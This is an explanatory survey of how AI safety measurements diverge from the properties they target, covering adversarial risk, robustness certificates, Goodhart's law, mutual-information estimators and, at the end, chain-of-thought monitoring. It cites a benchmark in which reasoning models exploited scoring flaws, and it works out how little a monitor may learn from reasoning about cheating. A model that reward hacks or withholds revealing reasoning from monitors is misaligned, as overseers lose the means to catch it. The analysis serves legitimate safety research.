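# The gap between what AI safety methods promise and what they measure

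## What a method aims to control and what it measures

Many AI safety methods come with a mathematical justification. For a privacy method, this may be a limit on what an outsider can learn about any one person in the training data, and for a robustness method, a radius within which no change to an image alters the label a model gives it. These quantities are precisely defined, but usually nobody can compute them for a model of realistic size, so researchers compute and report a more convenient quantity instead. How much of the original justification still applies to the reported quantity varies considerably by method, and a few terms are needed to distinguish the cases.

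The *target quantity* is the mathematically defined quantity for which a method's guarantee or justification holds. Statisticians call it the estimand. The methods article *What Is Your Estimand?* urges researchers to state it as carefully as they estimate it, in terms that do not depend on any statistical model. A *surrogate* is a computable quantity used in place of the target. An *estimator* is a rule that turns finite data, or a finite search, into a number meant to approximate the target or the surrogate. An *upper bound* is a value that the true quantity cannot exceed, and a *lower bound* is a value that it cannot fall below.

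The exchange often takes more than one step. Image classifiers have a well-known weakness for adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the model answer wrongly. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, start from what a cautious user would want to know, the worst-case risk: the largest loss (a score of how wrong the answer is) on any input that could occur. To compute it one would have to search the whole input space, at a cost that can grow exponentially with the number of pixels, and know the right answer everywhere in it. They therefore turn to the adversarial risk L, which covers only the neighbourhoods of labelled images:

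L = average over images x of [the largest loss at any x′ within distance ε of x]

Even that maximum is out of reach. What papers report is the loss at whatever point one particular attack, f, manages to find:

L̂(f) = average over images x of [the loss at the x′ that attack f finds]

The difference between L and L̂ can be very large. One defence for photographs, which cleans up each image before classifying it, kept 75% accuracy under the kind of attack its designers had used. When Uesato and colleagues used a stronger search for attacks, its accuracy fell to 0%. A second defence fell from 75% to below 10%. Adversarial training, in which developers train the model on attacked images, had a lower initial accuracy of 47%, but this hardly changed under the stronger search.

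That last result deserves as much attention as the collapses. Developers who use adversarial training minimise such a surrogate, and the robustness they obtained held up when someone searched harder for attacks. They have to use a surrogate because the worst case can't be computed. Medical trials similarly track blood pressure because strokes take too long to count.

### Three quantities that recur

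*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A researcher might use it to ask how much a model's internal state reveals about the person whose text it is processing. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a foregone conclusion. Mutual information is then

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Let X be a fair coin flip and Y a report of it that is wrong one time in ten. The report leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, or 0.37 nats in the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

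*KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)]

KL divergence is not symmetric, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads 99% of the time, D(P‖Q) is 2.33 bits, while D(Q‖P) is only 0.92 bits. The two differ because the formula gives heavy weight to outcomes that are common under the first distribution and rare under the second. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of X and Y and the distribution the pair would have if the two were independent, so any problem in measuring KL divergence can also affect mutual information.

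A *causal effect* is what changes in an outcome Y when someone sets X to a chosen value, as opposed to merely noticing which value X has. Writing do(X=1) for such an intervention, the average effect is

E[Y | do(X=1)] − E[Y | do(X=0)],

where E stands for the average. Imagine a unit inside a language model that is active on every harmful request and on no harmless one, in a model that refuses 90% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless. Refusals are then 80 percentage points more common when the unit is active. If forcing the unit on or off leaves both refusal rates where they were, its causal effect is nonetheless zero, since the content of the request was driving the unit and the refusal alike.

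### Where a gap can enter

Five kinds of gap can arise between the property people care about and the number in a published table: the wrong target, substitution, estimation, implementation and optimisation.

A proof can be correct and still concern something other than safety. A robustness certificate proves that no change smaller than a given radius alters a classifier's answer, and that radius is usually described as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that it bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label, because nothing in the proof shows that the present label is correct. They give the example of a classifier that returns the same answer, with the same confidence, for every input. This classifier is useless, yet every input gets a certificate. An image that an attacker has already altered can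 get one too. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends such certificates as a minimal requirement for security-critical uses and as a way out of the contest between new attacks and new defences. The two positions are compatible, because the defence concerns whether resistance to small changes is necessary, while the objection concerns whether proving it is enough.

Unlearning methods, which are meant to make a trained model forget particular data, have the same difficulty. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removing the influence of training examples on a model's parameters from suppressing certain content in its outputs. It identifies five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the techniques do, and concludes that unlearning methods alone cannot achieve some of those aims even in principle.

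Substitution is the step from an accepted target to a bound on it, or to an easier quantity with no fixed relation to it. The move from worst-case risk to risk near labelled images is one example. Mutual information supplies another, by way of an inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan. For any bounded function f,

D(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[f] − ln E_Q[e^f],

with the result in nats. Researchers let a neural network play the part of f and train it to make the right-hand side as large as possible, in the hope that it ends up near the left. Here at least the direction of the error is known, since the right-hand side never exceeds the divergence. An easier quantity chosen for convenience seldom offers that much.

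Researchers can only estimate the quantities in these formulas. The averages are over whole distributions, but researchers have only samples. The maxima are over every point in a region, but researchers search it with an attack that takes a limited number of steps. Training introduces similar errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that because of them a trained model almost never satisfies its stated objective, whether or not that objective was the right one. The model class may not contain the best solution (approximation error), the training data are a finite and often skewed sample (estimation error), and the training algorithm stops short of the optimum (optimisation error).

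Implementation is the least discussed of the five. Proofs about neural networks treat them as functions of real numbers, but computers round. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ evaluates to 0 in single precision, a common 32-bit number format, and to 1 in double precision. The order of operations also matters, and parallel hardware may change that order from one run to the next. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that a verifier can correctly bound the output of the real-number network but fail to bound the output of the deployed one. They point out that verifying at higher precision does not help unless the deployed network also runs at that precision. They suggest fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors have a known limit, which would narrow the gap but require people to change how they deploy networks.

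Optimising for a surrogate changes its relation to the target, even though the surrogate may have tracked the target well beforehand. Once a developer trains or selects models for a high score, the top-scoring models are disproportionately those for which the score is misleading. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named for the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them to control outcomes. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe overoptimisation, the use of a metric past the point where improving it further helps. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists their four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The regressional mechanism, the mildest, is an imperfect correlation, as when a basketball team picks its players on height alone. In the extremal mechanism,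 optimisation pushes the system outside the range in which the correlation was observed.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) formalise this idea in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They write the surrogate as the goal plus a discrepancy and ask what happens to the expected goal as the surrogate's score rises without limit. There are four possible outcomes, and in two of them the goal still reaches its maximum. If the goal and discrepancy are independent and normally distributed, and the goal has four times the discrepancy's variance, then the expected goal among cases scoring above a high threshold m is about 0.8m. More optimisation therefore still improves the expected goal, even though the correlation between score and goal within that top group shrinks towards zero. In one example where the discrepancy is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are less rare, the expected goal instead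 falls towards its minimum. For one setting of the tail, each doubling of the threshold cuts the expected goal to about a quarter.

Goodhart's law explains only some misleading measurements. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, comes close to applying it to all of them. It treats benchmark failures and alignment failures as one problem, in which a proxy diverges from its target under optimisation pressure. That description fits reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in its scoring. The survey cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited such flaws in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a sibling trained further by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%, but it calls this single comparison within one model family only suggestive. A certificate for the wrong property, a sample that is too small and a rounding error all mislead even when nobody has optimised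 anything. These problems need different remedies, since reducing optimisation pressure would not, for example, fix a proof about the wrong network.

The places where gaps arise interact. Uesato and colleagues suspected that several of the defences they broke had exploited weaknesses in particular attacks, which made adversarial inputs hard to find without removing them. They call the difference L − L̂ the model's *obscurity* to the attack. An estimation gap already existed, and people who developed defences against a weak attack could easily widen it without meaning to.

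### The direction of an error

An error that makes a model look less safe than it is wastes effort, while an error that makes it look safer leaves the safety guarantee unsupported. The size of an error alone is therefore a poor guide to whether it matters, and it helps to check whether a reported figure can overstate safety, understate it, or both.

Adversarial search gives a lower bound on risk, because every harmful input it finds is real. This bound is optimistic, since the true risk may be any amount higher, including when the search finds nothing. A guarantee requires an upper bound. The directions are reversed for distances. The nearest failure found gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest failure that exists, and a guarantee requires a lower bound. Whether a bound is cautious also depends on its use. A lower bound on mutual information is cautious when a developer wants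 a representation to keep the information, and optimistic when the information is a leak.

A test that finds no harmful answers is good evidence about common harms but close to worthless for rare ones. If a tester sends a model n prompts and sees no harmful answer, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 3/n, a medical rule of thumb that *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives for drug trials. For 520 prompts, the size of the benchmark AdvBench, that is 0.58%, or about 5,800 harmful answers in a million. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a paper from a security company's research lab, computes how far a clean result should shift the odds between a given harm rate and half that rate. If the higher rate is 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the lower one by almost 14. If the higher rate is 0.1%,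 the factor is only 1.3. These calculations assume roughly independent trials and a count of zero. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a reported 0% with no denominator or rounding convention does not establish that the count was zero.

A subtler mistake is to treat an estimate of a bound as a bound. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality always holds for exact averages, but McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, explain why it can fail when the averages are estimated from samples. The term E_Q[e^f] is the average of an exponential, so events too rare to appear in the sample may account for nearly all of it. For example, let Q give probability 1/1,000 to some set A, and let P be Q restricted to A. The true divergence is ln 1,000, about 6.9 nats. If f is 20 on A and 0 elsewhere,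 the exact lower bound is also about 6.9 nats. But if we draw 1,000 samples from Q, there is a 37% chance that none lands in A, and the estimated "lower bound" is then 20 nats, almost three times the true divergence. The CLEVER score, an estimate of a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, can be misread in the same way.

Valid pessimistic figures exist but take more work to produce. Developers who test an AI agent before release can repair the failures they see, but they worry about kinds of failure they have not seen yet. A classic estimator, Good–Turing, approximates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by the share of observations whose kind has appeared exactly once. If seven kinds of failure each appeared once in 1,000 sessions, the estimate would be 0.7%, and the true chance could be higher or lower. In *Controlling the Probability of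 Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) instead construct an upper bound that holds at every step of testing simultaneously, with a probability the developer chooses. Simultaneity matters because developers look at the results as they go and stop when they like them, which invalidates the guarantee of a bound designed for one fixed moment. On records of real coding agents, their bound was also tighter than a Good–Turing bound with the standard correction for repeated looks. The basic form assumes that test inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution as deployment and that each failure is judged correctly. Li and colleagues extend it to test inputs from a different distribution and to labelling done partly by a cheap automated judge.

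## Mutual information and its estimates

Mutual information is harder to estimate than a failure rate, which testers can bound by counting failures. It depends on the whole joint distribution of two variables, including parts that a sample may miss. A researcher who wants to know how much a hidden layer reveals about a network's input, or how much a model's answers reveal about a secret, has only samples from that distribution. The usual methods give reasonable estimates on small problems but can be badly wrong on large ones. In the late 2010s, bad estimates misled researchers who were debating why deep networks work.

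### From samples to a number

Binning, the simplest method, divides the range of each variable into intervals, counts how often each combination of intervals (a cell) occurs, and treats the observed shares as probabilities. This works in one or two dimensions, but each further dimension multiplies the number of cells. Ten intervals per dimension make 100 cells in two dimensions and 10²⁰ in twenty, nearly all of them empty. Even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions, and Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) report in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* that traditional methods often break down when the two variables together have more than about ten.

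Neural estimators work without dividing the data into cells. The best known is the Mutual Information Neural Estimator, or MINE, which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018. It trains a network, the critic, to raise the Donsker–Varadhan bound, E_P[f] − ln E_Q[e^f], where f is the critic's score for a pair. Samples from P are pairs as they occur in the data, such as images with their captions. The researcher shuffles the captions to get samples from Q, under which X and Y are independent.

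The best critic scores each pair by the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under P to its probability under Q. With that critic and exact averages, the bound equals the mutual information.

Contrastive estimators turn the problem into a multiple-choice test. The critic sees one x and n candidate values of y, and has to pick out the true partner. In Contrastive Predictive Coding, which van den Oord and colleagues proposed in 2018 and whose objective usually goes by the name InfoNCE, the estimate is the average over a batch of

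ln [ g(xᵢ, yᵢ) / ((1/n) Σⱼ g(xᵢ, yⱼ)) ],

where g is a positive score. The true partner's own score is one of the n terms in the sum, so the fraction can never exceed n and the estimate can never exceed ln n. For a batch of 128 the limit is 4.85 nats, or 7 bits. A critic that finds the right partner every time reaches the same 7 bits whether the true value is 8 bits or 800. Raising the limit by one bit means doubling the batch, and, as Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, point out, the number of pairs to score grows with the square of n.

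### How much a sample can certify

MINE's formula has no such limit, but McAllester and Stratos proved that a similar one applies to every lower bound that comes with a guarantee.

Their informal argument starts from the most favourable sample imaginable. Suppose the critic's scores lie between 0 and F, every true pair in the sample scores F, and every shuffled pair scores 0. The estimate is then F. But an event with probability 1/N has at least a one-in-four chance of not appearing in N draws. If the critic would have given that event the score F, it contributes e^F/N to the true average of e^f over shuffled pairs. Anyone who promises a valid lower bound has to allow for this, and what remains is

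F − ln(e^F/N) = ln N.

F has cancelled out. However extreme the critic's scores, the researcher can defend a bound of only ln N.

Switching to another inequality does not help. Suppose a researcher knows P completely and draws N samples from Q to bound D(P‖Q) from below. Let Q′ be a mixture that follows Q with probability 1 − 1/N and P with probability 1/N. Q′ gives every outcome at least 1/N of the probability that P gives it, so D(P‖Q′) is at most ln N. Yet at least a quarter of the time, N draws from Q′ include nothing from P and are indistinguishable from draws from Q. A rule that often returned a lower bound above ln N for samples from Q would therefore also return one too often for samples from Q′, where it would be false.

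For mutual information the theorem is as follows. Take any rule that turns N sample pairs into a number, and suppose that, for every possible distribution, the number is at or below the true mutual information with probability at least 99%. Then, if N is at least 50, the number is at most

2 ln N + 5 nats

with probability at least 96%, whatever distribution the samples came from. The 2 comes from the birthday problem. If a distribution has many more than N² equally rare outcomes, N draws will probably contain no repeats, so the sample looks much the same whether the number of such outcomes is merely large or infinite.

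With a million samples, ln N is 13.8 and the ceiling is 32.6 nats, or 47 bits. That is less than the 52 bits in a random eight-character password made from the 94 printable keyboard characters. A thousand times as much data would raise the ceiling by only 20 bits.

The result contradicts a theorem in the MINE paper that the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows only polynomially. McAllester and Stratos traced the conflict to a misuse of Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average. The limit depends on the range of the values being averaged. MINE's proof used the range of the critic's score where it needed the range of the score's exponential. If scores run from 0 to 20, their exponentials run up to about 485 million. With the correction, the error bound grows exponentially with the range of the scores.

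People worried about leaks may want the opposite guarantee, an upper bound on the information that escapes. That requires a lower bound on H(X|Y), the remaining uncertainty about the secret. McAllester and Stratos proved that guaranteed lower bounds on entropy have the same kind of logarithmic limit. They explain that this is unsurprising, because such a bound would amount to a proof that no model, however advanced, could predict the data better than the bound allows.

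The theorem covers only rules that must work for every distribution, so prior knowledge can remove the ceiling. Suppose a developer plants a random 100-bit key, so H(X) is exactly 100 bits, and a decoder fixed in advance recovers the key from a model's output almost every time. The decoder's average log loss (the number of bits of surprise at the correct answer) is an upper bound on H(X|Y), so the mutual information is at least 100 bits minus that loss. If the decoder always gives every key at least a hundredth of the probability that uniform guessing would, no loss can exceed about 107 bits. A standard confidence interval from 1,000 fresh trials then has a margin of about 5.5 bits, and the developer can certify roughly 94 bits. Without knowing how the key was generated, nobody could certify more than 27 bits from 1,000 samples.

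### Estimates without a guarantee

An estimator without a guarantee might still be accurate. Song and Ermon examined how neural estimators behave in practice and found that sampling causes trouble even with a perfect critic. Let r be the true ratio of probabilities under P and Q. Its average under Q is exactly 1, but its variance is at least e^I − 1, where I is the mutual information in nats. The average of r over n samples therefore has variance of at least

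(e^I − 1)/n.

When the mutual information is 10 nats, the average estimated from 128 samples has a standard deviation of at least 13, although its true value is 1. Keeping the variance near 1 would take about 22,000 samples at 10 nats and 485 million at 20. MINE takes the logarithm of this average, and in large samples the variance of its estimate has the same lower bound.

Song and Ermon's remedy, an estimator called SMILE, clips extreme scores before averaging their exponentials. In their tests, its variance was nearly two orders of magnitude lower than that of an older unclipped estimator, with similar bias. But clipping can make the estimate too high, so even the exact version is no longer a lower bound on mutual information. Abdelaleem and colleagues later tested SMILE on data whose true mutual information was 8 bits, and it greatly overestimated this value as the sample grew.

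Nobody knows the true mutual information for real images, so Song and Ermon tested whether estimates had three properties that the true value must have. They let X be an image and Y its top few rows, using handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). An estimate should be zero when Y contains no rows. It should not change when the researcher adds a second copy of the same image with fewer rows showing, since the copy contains nothing new. It should double when the researcher uses two independent images instead of one.

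None of the estimators passed all three tests. MINE failed the copying test on the digits. The contrastive estimator and SMILE passed it, but for independent images the estimates from all three methods doubled only when just a few rows were visible. With many rows, the second image added almost nothing to the estimate. The estimate from a method that models the probability distributions explicitly doubled almost perfectly, but it was not zero for independent variables. Song and Ermon concluded that training a network to raise such an estimate may have little to do with raising mutual information, even when the resulting network is useful.

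An estimator's failure to double its estimate when the information doubles would matter in a leakage test. An auditor who measured how much information a model reveals about two unrelated people might get roughly the figure for one of them.

### The dispute over compression

The best-known case of a misleading estimate concerns a theory of why deep networks generalise, that is, why they do well on data they have not seen. The information bottleneck, which Tishby and colleagues proposed in 2000, is a way to define a good summary T of an input X when the goal is to predict a label Y. The summary should make

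I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

as small as possible. It should discard as much of the input as it can while keeping what bears on the label, and β sets the exchange rate between the two. Tishby and his student Ravid Shwartz-Ziv applied the idea to the hidden layers of neural networks. As Shwartz-Ziv (2021), in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, sets out the theory, training has two phases: a fast one in which the network fits the data, and a slow one in which its layers compress the input. On this account, compression helps networks to generalise.

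The evidence came from an experiment they published in 2017. The network had 12 binary inputs, giving 4,096 possible patterns, and a few narrow hidden layers. Its units used the tanh function, which levels off at −1 and 1. The researchers binned each unit's output and estimated I(X;T) for every layer throughout training. The estimate rose and then fell for a long time, as the theory predicted. When Saxe and colleagues repeated the study in 2018 with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and grow without limit for positive ones, they saw no compression phase. At that point, compression seemed to depend on the activation function.

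Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that I(X;T), the quantity supposedly falling in the tanh network, could not fall. The network is deterministic, and tanh always gives a larger output for a larger input. For almost all choices of weights, different input patterns therefore produce different activations, however close together, so the exact activations identify the input. With 4,096 equally likely patterns, I(X;T) equals the entropy of the input, ln 4096 or about 8.3 nats, in every layer throughout training. If the inputs are continuous, it is infinite.

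Binning can make the estimated mutual information fall even when the true value stays constant. For example, a unit might have four equally likely inputs and an output between 0 and 1, divided into bins of width 0.25. Early in training the outputs are 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, which fall in four different bins, so the estimate is 2 bits. Later the outputs are 0.01, 0.02, 0.98 and 0.99, which fall in only two bins, so the estimate is 1 bit. The true mutual information is 2 bits throughout, because the four outputs still differ. Goldfeld and colleagues showed the same dependence on bin size in the original network. As they shrank the bins, the curves flattened out at 8.3 nats.

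They then asked what the falling curve had measured. To give I(X;T) a finite value that could change, they built networks that add a little random noise to the output of every hidden unit, during both training and use. The mutual information then depends on how many groups of inputs remain distinguishable through the noise. In a noisy version of the 2017 network, the mutual information and the binned quantity rose and fell together. Both fell when the activations for inputs of the same class clustered. The 2017 curves therefore tracked a real change in the network, the geometric clustering of its activations, rather than a loss of information.

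In larger networks, binning fails even as a measure of clustering. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits and used only two bins per unit. The estimate stayed close to ln 10,000, about 9.2 nats, in every layer throughout training, because the layers had enough units to give almost every one of the 10,000 images its own combination of bins. The network did cluster the images, but they had to detect this from single units and from the distances between pairs of images.

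They also found reason to doubt that compression causes generalisation. When they constrained the weights of the noisy tanh network so that few units saturated, compression almost disappeared, while test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the constraint. In the unconstrained network, test loss began to rise at about epoch 3,200, while two layers were still compressing. This single comparison between tiny networks shows that a network can generalise well without compressing, but leaves open whether compression helps in other cases.

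*Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) partly defended compression. Chelombiev and colleagues accepted that the true mutual information is infinite and that any finite figure depends on the estimation procedure, but argued that Saxe and colleagues had used a bad procedure for ReLU networks. ReLU activations have no upper limit, and the largest ones in different layers and epochs can differ by a factor of a hundred. If the bins cover one fixed range throughout training, the activations of a layer with small values may all fall in the lowest bin, which hides any change in them. Chelombiev and colleagues instead chose new bins for each layer and epoch so that every bin held the same number of distinct values. In a second method, they scaled the added noise to the layer's largest activation.

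With these adjustments, some ReLU networks did compress. Others with the same design but different random starting weights did not, and the average over 50 starts showed no clear phases. Networks using three other activation functions that do not saturate at both ends showed compression on average. Penalising large weights, a common way to prevent overfitting, made ReLU networks compress strongly. Across networks, however, only compression in the final layer was correlated with better generalisation, although the theory also concerns the hidden layers.

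These results are good evidence against the claim that only saturating units compress, which Goldfeld and colleagues had also rejected after seeing clustering in a network with no nonlinearity. The results are weaker evidence against the main objection. The bins or the noise change with the layer's own activity, so a falling curve means that the activations have bunched together relative to their current spread, which is again a geometric property.

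In the closing discussion of his thesis, Shwartz-Ziv acknowledged that information is hard to measure in deterministic networks and that later studies of compression and generalisation had given mixed results. He asked whether poor estimators might be to blame, or whether the theoretical bounds linking information to generalisation were too loose to be useful. To avoid the measurement problem, he studied infinite collections of infinitely wide networks, for which he could calculate many of the quantities directly. He reported that compressing the input did contribute to generalisation in these networks. That result applies to an idealised family of networks and does not validate the 2017 measurement. Only the clustering observed in the 2017 experiment still stands, and these studies do not settle how it relates to generalisation.

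### What the remedies cost

Adding noise makes the mutual information finite, and Goldfeld and colleagues proved that their estimate converges to it. But the error shrinks like c^d/√n, where n is the number of samples, d is the number of units in the layer and c is a constant, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the layer's width. Even for the small 2017 network, guaranteeing an error of about 0.8 would have taken 4 billion samples. Goldfeld and colleagues used 4 million, after checking that more made no difference.

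The measured compression also depends on the amount of noise. In the tanh network, doubling the noise level from 0.005 to 0.01 left only very mild compression, because the larger noise had already blurred together the points that training would later merge. The measurement also describes the noisy network, which can be less accurate than one without noise. The digit classifier made about 50 errors in 10,000 images both without noise and at a noise level of 0.1, but about 2,200 at 0.5.

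McAllester and Stratos suggested estimating the two entropies in I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) separately. They train one model to predict X alone and another to predict X from Y, then subtract the second model's average log loss from the first's. Each loss is an upper bound on the corresponding entropy, and a moderate sample is enough to estimate it accurately, even when the loss is large. They compared the method with others on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables, for which a formula gives the true mutual information.

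| True value | Donsker–Varadhan | MINE | Contrastive | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 18.4 | 10.3 | 9.4 | 4.8 | 18.4 |
| 106.3 | 62.0 | 34.6 | 4.85 | 104.2 |

The comparison makes every method look better than it should, because McAllester and Stratos tuned each one's settings against the known answer. The contrastive estimate reached its ceiling of ln 128. No guaranteed lower bound could be expected to exceed about 31 nats with the run's 384,000 samples, so the Donsker–Varadhan figure of 62 cannot have come from a procedure with a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos say that this method often fails numerically and that such high values are unrepresentative of it. Their own method had an easy test because simple models fit Gaussian data well, although it did about equally well with a model of slightly the wrong shape.

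On real text, the estimated mutual information was 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for English sentences paired with their German translations. Shuffling the pairs, which brought the true value near zero, gave estimates of −2.4 and −2.6 bits. Mutual information cannot be negative, so the shuffled results indicate the size of the error, at least near zero. Certifying 120 bits without assumptions would take about 10¹⁷ pairs, but the article dataset had 68,348 for training.

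The estimate may be too high or too low, and nobody knows which, because it is the difference between two upper bounds. If the true entropies are 10 and 4 bits, the true mutual information is 6 bits. Losses of 11 and 4.5 bits would give an estimate of 6.5, and losses of 10.2 and 6 would give 4.2. A developer who tests for leaks this way can get a reassuringly low result merely because the second model was not good enough to find the secret.

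Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that neural estimates can be trusted only if the relationship between the variables is simple, even if the variables themselves are not. They generated pairs of 500-dimensional variables that shared 4 bits of information, with the dependence coming entirely from 10 hidden dimensions. Their estimate from 256 samples was almost exactly 4 bits. With 100 hidden dimensions, they recovered only part of the information from about 100,000 samples, and with 500 they could not get a reliable estimate.

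The procedure has checks that most estimators lack. It tracks the estimate on held-out data during training, stops where that estimate peaks, and reports the training-set value at that point. It repeats the calculation on halves, thirds and smaller fractions of the data. If the estimate changes linearly as the fractions shrink, the procedure extrapolates to an infinite sample and attaches an error bar. Otherwise, it reports failure. In a test on pairs of distorted handwritten digits that shared only the identity of the digit, the procedure estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 pairs. The true value was log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits.

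These results are consistent with the 2 ln N + 5 theorem because the error bars rely on assumptions about the data. The theoretical analysis assumes a Gaussian hidden structure, and Abdelaleem and colleagues warn that a straight line can mislead if the critic is too limited. They also report that their estimates never significantly exceeded the true value in any experiment, and they regard modest underestimates as a minor concern. A method that tends to underestimate suits scientists who want to avoid finding relationships that don't exist and developers who use an estimate as a training reward, but not someone checking that an erased concept has left no trace in a model.

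Sliced mutual information replaces the target altogether. Instead of comparing two high-dimensional variables, one projects each onto a random direction, measures the mutual information between the two resulting numbers, and averages over many pairs of directions:

SI(X;Y) = average over θ and φ of I(θ·X; φ·Y).

Sliced mutual information is the average mutual information between random one-dimensional projections of X and Y. Each term involves only two scalars, so the measure is easy to estimate in any dimension. Like mutual information, it is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. These properties have made it popular for studying deep networks, among other uses. Unlike mutual information, it can increase when the data are processed. Its supporters consider this an advantage because, they argue, the measure favours information that is easy to extract.

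Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Slicing*, argue that sliced mutual information favours repetition. They consider two Gaussian variables, X and Y, each with d independent components, where every component of X correlates with the matching component of Y. As the correlation approaches 1, mutual information grows without limit, but sliced mutual information levels off at 0.31 nats when d is 3 and at about 0.005 nats when d is 101. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the projections of X and Y onto them are almost independent even when X and Y are practically identical.

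Repeating one component along every axis removes the problem, because any two directions then pick up the same signal. In one experiment, Semenenko and colleagues sent a five-dimensional signal through a noisy channel. When they transformed the signal into five uncorrelated components, mutual information was 7.48 nats and sliced mutual information was 0.17. When they left the components as near-copies of one another, mutual information fell to 3.04 while the sliced measure rose to 1.82. Choosing by the sliced measure would therefore favour the design that transmits less than half as much information. Semenenko and colleagues also trained a network to represent handwritten digits by maximising each quantity. With sliced mutual information, the representation collapsed into redundancy within ten epochs, while ordinary mutual information gave separate clusters for the digits.

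Their exact formulas cover only Gaussian variables, and their benchmark distributions are simpler than real images. But a simple counterexample is enough to show that the two measures can move in opposite directions, and the decay with dimension also appeared in their non-Gaussian tests. Other researchers have proposed using sliced mutual information to audit differential privacy, a formal limit on what a system's output can reveal about any one person's data. Semenenko and colleagues object that in high dimensions an estimate may be statistically indistinguishable from zero even when the variables depend on each other, so a system that leaks data could pass the audit.

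## What written reasoning reveals about an answer

Many language models write out their reasoning, a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers have a second model, the monitor, read this text for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a programming test. Reading the reasoning helps only if it contains information about the answer that the prompt lacks. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) try to measure that information and to train models to supply more of it. They replace the quantity they care about several times before reaching one they can compute.

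### From accuracy to information

Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output, and Y a property of the output that the monitor has to predict, such as whether a program cheats. The target is the *uplift* δ, the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads X and Z minus that of the best possible monitor that reads X alone. If the prompt alone allows 70% accuracy and the reasoning raises this to 85%, the uplift is 0.15. Anwar and colleagues prove that

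0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;Z|X)),

where I(Y;Z|X) is the mutual information, in nats, between the reasoning and the property for someone who already knows the prompt.

The proof uses the fact that an ideal monitor's accuracy is the probability of the most likely value of Y. Reading Z changes the probabilities of the values of Y, and the highest probability cannot rise by more than the sum of the absolute changes. Pinsker's inequality limits that sum to √(2D), where D is the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old. The average of D is I(Y;Z|X), and an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average, so reading Z raises the monitor's average accuracy by at most √(2I(Y;Z|X)).

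At 0.02 nats the bound is √0.04 = 0.2, so the reasoning can add at most 20 percentage points. At 0.5 nats the bound reaches 1, and since no uplift can exceed 1, it rules nothing out at or above that level. The bound could be halved, to 0.1 at 0.02 nats, because probabilities sum to 1 and the highest can therefore rise by at most half the sum of the absolute changes.

Reasoning that contains little information about a property can therefore improve a monitor's accuracy only slightly, and even highly informative reasoning may not improve it at all. For example, if the reasoning raises the probability of cheating from 10% to 30%, the most likely answer is still that the model did not cheat. For a yes-or-no property that is equally likely to be present or absent given the prompt, Anwar and colleagues calculate that a monitor needs at least 0.53 bits of information to reach 90% accuracy and at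 least 0.92 bits to reach 99%.

### From one property to the whole output

Measuring I(Y;Z|X) requires correct labels for Y, and developers may not know in advance which property will matter. Anwar and colleagues therefore measure I(O;Z|X), the information between the reasoning and the entire output, which requires no labels. To relate the two, they split the information that Z gives about O and Y together in two ways:

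I(O,Y;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X)

I(O,Y;Z|X) = I(O;Z|X) + I(Y;Z|O,X)

Y depends only on the prompt and the output, so the reasoning adds nothing about Y for someone who knows both. The last term is therefore zero, and

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X).

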